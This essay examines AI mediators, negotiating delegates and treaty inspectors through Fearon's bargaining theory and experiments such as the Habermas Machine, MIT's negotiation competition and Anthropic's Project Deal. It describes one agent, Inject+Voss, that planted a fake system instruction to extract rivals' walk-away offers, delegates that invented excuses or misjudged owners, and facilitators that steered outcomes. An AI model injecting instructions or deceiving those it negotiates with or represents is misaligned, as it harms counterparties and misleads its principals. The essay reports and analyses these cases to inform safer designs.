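# Aligned AI as an aid to governance, bargaining and treaty verification

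## Why rivals fail to agree, and what AI is supposed to change

Rival governments often fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off, and so do rival companies. Several writers on AI governance propose using AI systems to help by mediating between parties, negotiating for them, forecasting events, advising leaders and checking whether each side keeps its promises. They hope this help will come early enough to change how states handle frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and especially how the United States and China handle their contest to build it. How much AI could change depends on why rivals fail to agree. Political scientists have a fairly precise explanation for wars, and much of it also applies to a race between AI developers.

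### A route that does not wait for superintelligence

Douglas (2025) presents the most ambitious form of the proposal in the LessWrong post *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. The post sketches a theory of victory, meaning an account of how achievable steps lead from the arrival of advanced AI to a good outcome. Douglas observes that almost nobody wants the world to end. If people end it anyway, he reasons, they will have failed at collective action, at steering their institutions or at working out what was true. He infers that there should be some threshold of competence in these things, possibly a high one, above which a civilisation largely stops endangering itself. AI progress raises the danger, but Douglas expects it also to bring very large gains in reasoning and coordination. He concludes that pursuing those gains may deserve higher priority than technical alignment, the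 work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

A reader of the post doubted that any permanent threshold exists, because the work of improving a society's judgement never ends. Douglas agreed, and argued instead for a tipping point past which a society can keep solving new problems. This more modest claim is easier to believe and barely weakens his argument, but his other concessions are more awkward for it. He concedes that the easy way to make a civilisation coherent is to put a dictator or a misaligned AI in charge, so the hard part is keeping it anchored to what is good. He also concedes that some people hold values that no discussion will reconcile. He expects adoption to be especially difficult in international coordination and democratic oversight, where his plan needs it most.

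The usual alternative is to build an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human that does what the people it acts for want, and then ask it to repair politics. A later essay, *Epistemics and coordination*, describes this as many people's tacit plan and proposes the reverse order: fix politics and ignorance first, then be reasonable about advanced AI. The usual plan requires people to align a system they may be unable to correct afterwards. Under Douglas's plan, they get help from weaker systems and can think more clearly when they decide whether and when to build stronger ones. They can also make progress in small steps and do much of the work without anyone's permission. Douglas accepts that this plan fails if capabilities advance too fast for anyone to put the helpful uses in place.

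He also writes that, in the limit, this approach lets people avoid the alignment problem for as long as necessary. That is true of superintelligence but much less so of the tools, because even a modest AI mediator has to reliably pursue what its legitimate principals intend, including when nobody is watching. Who those principals are depends on the job. A delegate negotiates for one party and should favour it, while a mediator serves every party. An inspector examines one party's confidential data and must give the other side the agreed findings and nothing else.

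Alignment alone would not be enough either. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann makes a close fit between a person and their AI representative central to her account of AI-assisted bargaining, but she warns against blind trust because even an aligned system can make mistakes, misread ambiguous instructions or be sabotaged. One of Douglas's readers raised a further problem for rivals, which is that it may be hard to create AI systems that are visibly not trying to help their developers. An American-built mediator could be honest and still be useless in Beijing if nobody there can confirm that it is honest.

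### The deal that ought to exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account of why rivals fail to settle. Both sides know before they start that war is destructive. They could agree at the outset to whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce, and keep what the fighting would destroy. Fearon asks what stops rational leaders from doing so.

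Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both states therefore do better than war under any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

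Fearon scales the prize to 1, writes p for A's chance of winning and cA and cB for the two sides' costs, and gets a bargaining range that runs from p − cA to p + cB. The width of the range is the sum of the costs, so a change in relative power shifts the range and changes who gets the better deal, but doesn't close it. The result also shows that expected gains on both sides don't explain war, though they are a common explanation for it. In the example, both sides expect to gain from fighting (50 and 30), but both would do better with a deal inside the range.

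This argument assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. It also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough to reach a split inside the range.

The same model can describe an AI race instead of a war. The prize is the power advanced AI confers, p is A's chance of getting there first, and the costs are what the race puts at risk. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the systems they build. The first is already included in p. The other two are costs, and they could be enormous. If each side's cost in the example rises from 10 to 30, the bargaining range widens to between 30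 and 90. In this model, a more dangerous race leaves more room for a deal, so the danger cannot be what stops the rivals from agreeing.

The analogy between war and an AI race is imperfect in two ways. Generals broadly agree that wars kill people, but leaders disagree about whether AI could escape control, and a leader who dismisses that risk sees a narrower range of acceptable deals than actually exists. The result of failed talks also differs, since states that fail to settle a dispute remain at peace until one attacks, while states that fail to settle an AI race keep racing.

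### Three reasons the deal fails

Fearon's first cause is private information, meaning facts about strength or resolve that one side knows and has reason to misstate. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B, knowing something about its own forces that A does not, puts its chance at 0.7. Then A will accept no less than 50 and B no less than 60, but there is only 100 to share. If they pooled what they knew, there would again be a range of deals that both prefer to war. But each can get a better deal by looking stronger than it is, and may also want to hide a real strength until it can use it. Fearon shows that in his model, an announcement that B can make without sacrifice ordinarily changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. B would always announce whatever drew the smallest demand, so A learns nothing from it. Signals that require a sacrifice, such as mobilising troops,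 do carry information, but they also bring war closer.

His example is the Russo-Japanese war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not persuade the Russians that they were overconfident, because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

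Both obstacles return in AI. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and the available measures of capability are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. A developer that proves its lead by showing how it got there also risks giving that lead away. Intentions are even harder to show. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses the problem in Fearon's later work on signalling, where a defender tries to show that it would fight. Here the leading state wants to show that if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would not use it to override its rival's sovereignty. Only the leading state knows whether this is true, and a rival that doubts it has a motive to strike first.

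The second cause, the commitment problem, can prevent a deal even when neither side has secrets. The deal fails because one side will later have the power and the incentive to break it. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep offering them once it is stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. The same problem arises when striking first brings a large advantage, and when the thing being negotiated is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders believed Stalin would use the gain to press for more.

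Advanced AI shares features with all these situations. Power could shift quickly, moving first could bring a large advantage, and chips or models conceded in one negotiation would strengthen the other side in the next. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states will change the relative payoffs. Yet it also describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which both the United States and China would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, provided that each could be sure of the other. These diagnoses call for different remedies. Good evidence is enough to resolve a trust dilemma, and Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would stay stuck in one if they could talk. But in a true commitment problem, even perfect evidence doesn't remove the temptation to break an agreement. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*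 (2025), a mathematical model of the race, suggests that the effect of verification (checking whether a party keeps an agreement) may change over time. In the model, verification slows the race during development but adds instability near the end, when a sudden breakout could decide the outcome.

Fearon gives little weight to the third cause, indivisible stakes, because states can usually add side payments, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Suppose two states, A and B, each back a candidate for a throne. A lottery that gives A's candidate a 60 per cent chance is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both should accept the lottery. But whoever loses the draw gets nothing and could still expect 50 or 30 from going to war, so it has reason to fight rather than honour the result. Powell (2006) therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment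 problem.

People who say that the first to build superintelligence will control the future are claiming that the prize is indivisible. One response is to build a system that rivals can share. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful AI system jointly. If they cannot agree on the policy it should follow, separate systems become more attractive and an arms race may begin, so the paper recommends early work on designs that suit joint ownership. Powell's point applies here too, because each nation would have to believe that the other could not later seize the shared system.

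### Causes outside the model

Fearon leaves out irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, though he thinks both matter. If states often disagreed because of secret military strength, a leader facing a stubborn rival in a crisis should lower his own estimate of winning, but Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way. Because war is complicated, he suggests that misjudging facts both sides have may cause more disagreement about power than secrets do. If he is right, better forecasting tools could help by reducing these misjudgements.

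They can do much less about people who want the race. Rendall and colleagues cite the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advised Congress in 2024 to set up a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach artificial general intelligence first, and President Trump, who wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" So far, they do not find China equally intent on racing. Mistaken beliefs may explain some of this enthusiasm, but perhaps not all of it. *Epistemics and coordination* lists people who would accept a risk to everyone for a chance at their own or their family's immortality, people who would rather see annihilation than an enemy's victory, and people who profit now from risks that others bear.

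Preferences like these can eliminate the bargaining range. In the first example, if A's leader gains 15 from racing itself, in votes or prestige, instead of losing 10, State A will hold out for 75, while B will concede no more than 70. An AI system that searched every possible deal would correctly report that none is acceptable to both states.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so chance partly determines which disputes end in fighting. A tool that weakens one of those conditions would therefore lower the odds of a breakdown, but a single success or failure would be weak evidence of whether the tool had worked.

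### Matching the tools to the causes

Advocates of these tools have already linked some of them to the reasons rivals fail to agree. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists forecasting systems that could align the parties' expectations, negotiation tools that could process secrets in confidence, and AI arms inspectors that would not leak information. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, cites Fearon in attributing some wars to difficulty sharing information and making reliable commitments. The table matches six functions to the causes they target.

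| Function | What the AI system does | Cause it targets | What must hold for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediating | Hears all parties in confidence and proposes terms | Private information; stakes that look indivisible | Parties trust it with secrets and have reason to tell it the truth |
| Negotiating | Bargains for one party across many possible packages | Deals missed for lack of time; stakes that look indivisible | It understands its principal's interests and serves them |
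| Forecasting | Gives both sides one estimate of what racing would bring | Misperception; conflicting estimates of strength | Both sides accept its track record |
| Advising | Tests a leader's assumptions and plans | Misperception | It does not flatter, and the leader listens |
| Inspecting | Examines confidential data and reports only agreed findings | Private information about compliance; distrust of promises | One side trusts it not to leak, the other trusts its findings |
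| Binding | Carries out or enforces terms that a party might later want to break | Commitment problems | No party can switch it off, retrain it or go round it |

A state that would bluff its rival has the same reason to bluff a mediator, even a confidential one, if the mediator's proposal depends on what the state tells it. Economists have proved limits on what any bargaining procedure can achieve while the parties hold private information. An inspector is in a stronger position because it looks at the data itself. Inspection cannot remove the temptation to break out of an agreement, but early warning may give the other side time to respond.

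The third column omits domestic politics and a real desire to race. An adviser may persuade a leader who has misjudged the risks, but can do little to sway one who correctly believes that racing benefits him personally.

AI may also worsen the causes of disagreement it is supposed to remove. Rendall and colleagues expect it to spread deception and propaganda, and to enable covert cyberattacks that leave a state overestimating its own strength. One of Douglas's readers compared AI to the internet, which someone in 1980 might well have expected to transform coordination, but which made matters both better and worse. Douglas replied that he expects the same of current language models by default. He based the case for deliberate work on a few differences: the heads of AI companies are somewhat worried about causing extinction, few people control AI, and much of the benefit could come from helping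 a small number of powerful people.

Tools that let a state commit to keeping a treaty can also let it commit to carrying out a threat. Forethought warns that such tools could start a race to extort opponents, or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them.

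## The Habermas Machine: AI mediation in group decisions

A team at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, to help small groups of citizens find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 5,734 British residents. The team named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The experiments date from 2023 and the system's language models are now old, but its design remains a reference point for later work on AI mediation.

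### How the system works

The Habermas Machine is a caucus mediator, which means that it deals with each participant privately before proposing something to the whole group. The participants never talk to one another. In the main experiments, groups of about five considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question went through the same steps:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion, usually with reasons.
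2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this simulated election to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule selects one.
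6. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, the participants rank these, and finally they choose between the best revised statement and the best original.

The team trained both models on data from 2,473 earlier participants. The drafting model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from participants' rankings. This specialised training helped the system outperform Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model given only instructions.

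The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares draft statements in pairs. Suppose seven people discuss the voting age and the system has three drafts. Draft A lowers the age to 16 for all elections, B lowers it for local elections only, and C keeps it at 18. Three people rank them A, B, C. Two rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone voted only for their favourite, A would win with three votes. But four of the seven prefer B to A, and five prefer B to C. The rule picks B because it beats both other drafts, although only two people rank it first. The rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a language model writes them.

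### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, which raised their ratings, but members still endorsed them more strongly once the team controlled for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

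That is a modest win over amateurs. In that comparison, neither the machine nor the human mediator could revise a draft after hearing objections, which is much of what a professional mediator does. Revision clearly helped the machine in three other sets of groups, where participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They also preferred revisions based on their critiques to revisions written without them, so the critiques themselves contributed to the improvement.

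The team measured agreement as the gap between the two sides of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views cannot explain the effect. The effect may owe more to the procedure than to the AI, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

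Participants said they had not changed their minds in 60.3 per cent of rounds and had moved closer to the group in 30.1 per cent.

A mediator that maximises approval might write only what the majority wants to hear. To check this, the team estimated how much weight each statement gave to each side. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions almost exactly that weight (0.29). After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statements pleased the majority and drew objections from the minority, which the machine then worked into the revisions. Although minorities gained influence over the text, opinions still moved towards the majority overall.

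The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in a virtual citizens' assembly that met for three one-hour sessions. Agreement rose again, and on five of the nine questions there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine cannot check facts, so a misinformed group could receive a well-drafted statement that repeats its errors.

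### Later experiments and pilots

Two experiments published in 2026 instead used AI to facilitate a live text chat among three people, and their results differ sharply.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool its facts to identify the right one. Some groups had an AI facilitator, which did not know the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised alternatives when the group seemed to be settling too early. All three members chose correctly in 32.6 per cent of groups without a facilitator and 56.5 per cent of groups with one.

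The facilitator messaged members privately in some groups and addressed everyone in others, and groups were equally accurate with either version. Only the public version clearly increased the number of private facts that members revealed about the right candidate, from an average of 1.7 to 2.3 out of six. The gain in accuracy therefore may not come entirely from members sharing more facts.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided real donations among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, but participants still preferred it, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although participation became no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process in the conditions where this steering occurred.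 These results suggest that the parties' satisfaction is not a reliable way to judge a mediator.

Perhaps the results differed because the hiring task had a right answer and the groups lacked information, whereas the charity task depended on what people valued. The Habermas Machine did bring people closer on questions of value, but it used private opinions and written revisions, while the charity groups had five minutes to chat. The experiments also used different models and instructions, so their results don't show which of these differences mattered.

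Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts in opinion they observed. But *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families introduce consistent biases when they draft or improve texts on contested topics. One mediator's neutrality therefore doesn't carry over to another, and each new mediator and each new version of its underlying model needs its own test.

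Public bodies have begun trials too. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes a project with Camden council in London. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them in adult social care, and 41 of them, selected at random to reflect the local population, then deliberated online over three sessions. Demos reports very positive feedback and says that seeing each other on video helped participants build relationships. The Habermas Machine's private procedure does not include this contact. The trial was still under way when Demos wrote, so this is evidence about participants' experience, not about the quality of the council's decisions.

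Some people may not want to take part in AI-mediated deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

Newer systems try to reduce participants' work. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies how to train AI representatives to act for people in the same kind of consensus procedure. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators can already combine thousands of opinions, but that people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It therefore has AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but participants must trust both the mediator and their own representative.

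Critics also question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. The objection has less force in diplomacy, where the parties often meet because they need an agreed text.

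### From citizens to states

The 2024 paper lists diplomatic negotiations among the machine's possible uses. But in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues call its use in multilateral negotiations speculative and suggest that AI might handle only a first phase, leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing practice. They also note that the machine assumes people state their preferences sincerely.

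British citizens discussing the voting age had little reason to do otherwise. Governments often would, and the seven-person example shows what they could gain. Suppose the three supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, hoping to sink the compromise:

| Pair | Honest rankings | After three people misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 4–3 | B wins 4–3 |
| B against C | B wins 5–2 | C wins 5–2 |
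| A against C | A wins 5–2 | A wins 5–2 |

Now each draft loses to one of the others. With three drafts, the Schulze method resolves such a circle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is B's 4–3 win over A. Draft A therefore wins, and the three people get their favourite by lying.

The trick is risky because if B's two supporters had preferred C to A, the same lie would have made C win, which was the liars' last choice. Participants in the experiments could not see each other's opinions, so they would have struggled to know when lying was safe. Governments, however, have intelligence services to find out what others think, and they meet the same rivals repeatedly. Tessler and colleagues warn that some people may learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, even without understanding it in detail.

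A participant can also attack the process more crudely, by writing an opinion designed to make the drafting model amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested such attacks using data from a 2023 British experiment. A combination of defences substantially reduced the failures, though better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

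Members of the hiring groups held private facts, but they earned a bonus only if everyone chose the best candidate, so none of them gained by hiding anything. Prompting a quiet member works when that person hasn't thought to speak, but it does little when a government stays silent to protect an advantage. The hiring result therefore applies more naturally within a government than between rivals. Córdova and colleagues give the example of American agencies that each held clues to the September 11 plot but failed to put them together.

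Nobody in the 2024 experiments had to carry out what the group endorsed. A participant could support a smaller prison population without having to help reduce it, and no one could gain later by breaking the agreement. The results are therefore no evidence about commitment problems. Approval may also be a misleading target, since a vague statement can win broad support by leaving the hard questions open. Between states, the dispute over those questions would return as soon as one of them had to comply. Tessler and colleagues worry that optimising for endorsement in very large groups could produce bland statements of this kind.

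The drafting could carry over to negotiations between rivals, who sometimes miss an acceptable deal because nobody has found the right wording or combination of terms. A mediator that tests many drafts against each side's stated views could help them find it. The unchanged opinions on Brexit suggest that such a mediator will help less where positions are already entrenched.

### Starting where the stakes are low

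Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a next step called "fast facilitation". An AI system would interview 3 to 300 people separately, map where they agree and disagree, and do background research. It would identify whose input was most likely to change its findings, then circulate proposals and revise them until they had broad support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible, citing the Habermas Machine and the progress of language models since 2024.

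The result becomes harder to check as groups grow, because no participant can easily tell whether a statement faithfully combines 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level.

Forethought recognises that users may lie to the system or hide instructions in their answers. It suggests that transparency may be enough protection, because others could look for abuse. That might work for a neighbourhood association, but rival governments will not publish their private positions. For confidential information, Forethought suggests services that could confirm a claim without revealing the evidence for it.

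One response to the gap between citizens and states is to start with low-stakes uses. Discussing negotiation by AI delegates, Forethought argues that such uses need less security and would be a good training ground for more serious ones. It suggests pilots such as negotiating the temperature of an office. By the time a foreign ministry considered such a system, the system's operators would have had years to correct misread opinions and poor drafts.

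This argument works well for faults that appear whatever the stakes. It is weaker for deception, because hardly anyone will seriously attack a mediator over a thermostat setting, and we learn little about dishonest users from a long record of honest ones. Growing trust is not enough either, because the charity participants reported more trust when the facilitators were steering them.

Low-stakes trials could still help if they included a reason to cheat. Researchers could give participants conflicting goals and valuable secrets, pay them for getting their own way, and let them break the agreement afterwards. Tessler and colleagues call for adversarial testing of strategic behaviour, and Forethought suggests building games with clear conditions for success and failure. Both experiments from 2026 instead rewarded their groups for agreeing.

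## AI agents that negotiate for people: the MIT competition and Project Deal

An AI delegate bargains for one party, so it has a reason to hide things and push for more, which the members of the facilitated groups lacked. Experiments with delegates therefore resemble rivalry between states more closely, even though the delegates were bargaining over used chairs and bicycles.

### Warm and ruthless agents

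In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report an online competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on the same small language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, in three exercises: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over the whole competition.

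In the chair negotiation, the two sides bargained only over price. The contracts had several terms, so the two sides could create value by trading one term for another. For instance, a tenant who badly wants to move in early might accept a longer lease from a landlord who cares mainly about its length. Claiming value means getting a larger share of the value the two sides create.

The team had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more points, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied, because they reached deals more often. When negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents earned slightly fewer points than cold ones and created no more joint value, while dominant agents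 claimed more value.

In regressions on an earlier, smaller set of the negotiations, the fitted chance of a deal in exercises with several terms rises from about 57 per cent for an agent with no warmth to about 73 per cent for one that scores 100, if neither is dominant. When they reached a deal, the warmest agents earned about 60 points less than the coldest, out of some 1,800, a difference of about 3 per cent. Still, warmth and dominance scores together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation between individual negotiations. Participants also chose their own styles, and those who wrote warm instructions may simply have written better ones.

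MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. The Art of the Deal was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport first and then exploit everything it had learned, and it did well at both creating and claiming value. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by setting out its aims, ranking the issues and fixing a walk-away point. Many participants drew the wrong lesson from the results of the preliminary round, and those who entered again made their agents colder and more dominant on average.

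An agent called Inject+Voss became one of the best at claiming value by sending its counterparts a fake system instruction. This told them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then held out for the terms they had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent of agents. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, its creator worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation for large corporations.

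This attack matters for diplomacy because a delegate has to know its principal's limits to bargain well. In the example from Fearon's model, state B prefers any share above 30 to war. If B's delegate leaks that number, state A can demand almost 70.

The competition consisted of single encounters, so a bad reputation could not hurt an agent in later negotiations. The model was also small and is now old. Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, since a side with poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly.

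### Trading through delegates at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the model, whereas the MIT team held the model constant and varied the instructions. For a week, AI delegates traded belongings for 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The delegates, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented.

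Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and participants didn't learn which one until they had completed a survey about all four. In that market, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

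Stronger models got better terms. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Across the four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

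Anthropic concludes that the people with weaker delegates did not notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The evidence from their overall preferences is weaker. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what Opus had got them. Chance could easily produce a split of 17 to 11, but so could a modest ability to tell the difference. Participants could compare their results from all four markets, but each market gave them a different bundle of things, which made a difference of a few dollars easy to overlook. A government would find it even harder to notice a disadvantage, because it can't rerun a negotiation with a better delegate.

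In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. This doesn't contradict the MIT result, because Project Deal's 69 people were too few to reveal a small effect of style, while each MIT agent held hundreds of negotiations.

Some delegates misjudged or misdescribed their owners. One bought a snowboard identical to the one its owner already had, and another invented a recent house move to explain a slow reply. The market was also friendly, because the traders were volunteers and colleagues and Anthropic did not set out to make it competitive.

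### When one side has the better agent

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* also reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 per cent more in retail negotiations than they would have if the agents had been evenly matched. The article describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent committed them to $900.

The overspending would worry a foreign ministry more than the 2 per cent. A delegate that bargains badly but respects its walk-away point gets its side a poor share that is still better than war. If it ignores that point, it can agree to terms worse than war, and its government will then have strong reason to disown them.

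*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI negotiators with MBA students finishing a negotiation course. In a job-offer exercise with several terms, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a measure of the joint value they created. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model in Project Deal, averaged 0.800. The researchers then gave the models a planning aid that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round. With this aid, Opus 4.5 improved to 0.903 and GPT-5 improved slightly, to 0.970, and no model remained significantly worse than the students.

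A state with a weaker model might therefore close some of the gap by building better software around it. But the exercise paired each model with itself and measured joint value, so it doesn't show that the planning aid protects a weaker agent from a stronger one.

*LLM Rationalis* reports less encouraging results for AI negotiators. It compared human negotiators with four leading language models and found that the models anchored at the extremes of the possible range and did not adapt to how much leverage they had. It also found that more capable models did not bargain better. The studies used different exercises, and an agent that does well in one kind of bargaining may do badly in another.

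*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) tested AI agents in a seven-player game. Agents that could negotiate with one another won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that chose their moves in the same way but could not communicate. Their extra wins came at the expense of players outside the deals, and the worry about collusion between negotiating agents is that it would harm outsiders in the same way.

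### A delegate for each side and a mediator between them

Forethought proposes a design that combines the delegate with the mediator. Each party has its own AI delegate, and the delegates communicate through a neutral AI system. A negotiation would go roughly like this:

1. Each delegate reads the background documents and questions its principal until it has a working model of what the principal wants.
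2. The mediator talks privately with each delegate or its principal, and keeps what it hears from the other side.
3. The mediator searches for deals that all parties would think well of and proposes them to the delegates.
4. A delegate goes back to its principal when something important comes up that it cannot judge. At the end it brings a proposal and explains why getting more would be difficult.

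The fourth step adds the supervision that Project Deal lacked. Routing everything through the mediator could also stop one delegate from slipping a false instruction to another, as Inject+Voss did, although a dishonest party could still try this on the mediator. A trusted third party would run the mediator or, for higher stakes, its code would be open to inspection and protected by cryptography. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes uses does not exist yet. It also considers the delegate's loyalty an unsolved problem, because a system may learn to please its principal in the short term instead of serving their deeper interests.

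Forethought also concedes that, because of "impossibility theorems", a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator unless the parties give up many good deals. It hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps or helps only a little, or in which parties can't easily tell when lying would help. The best-known impossibility theorem can be used to calculate how much the parties must give up to remove the incentive to lie.

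### The price of honest answers

In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, no procedure can bring about every trade that would benefit both a buyer and a seller. The theorem assumes that each side knows what the item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other side, and that the two values are independent. The possible values must also overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. Finally, either side may walk away, and no outsider adds money.

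In the standard case, each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer values the thing more than the seller does in half of all pairings. If all of those pairs traded, the average gain across all pairings would be 1/6.

Suppose a mediator asks both sides for their values and, whenever the buyer's figure is higher, sets a price halfway between the two. A buyer will then report too low a value, because that lowers the price and loses only the trades that were barely worth making. A seller will report too high a value for the same reason. If the buyer's true value is v and the seller's is c, one pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other is:

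- the buyer reports 2v/3 + 1/12;
- the seller reports 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer with a value of 0.8 reports about 0.62, and a seller with a value of 0.6 reports 0.65. They would gain 0.2 between them by trading, but the mediator finds no deal. When both sides report this way, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

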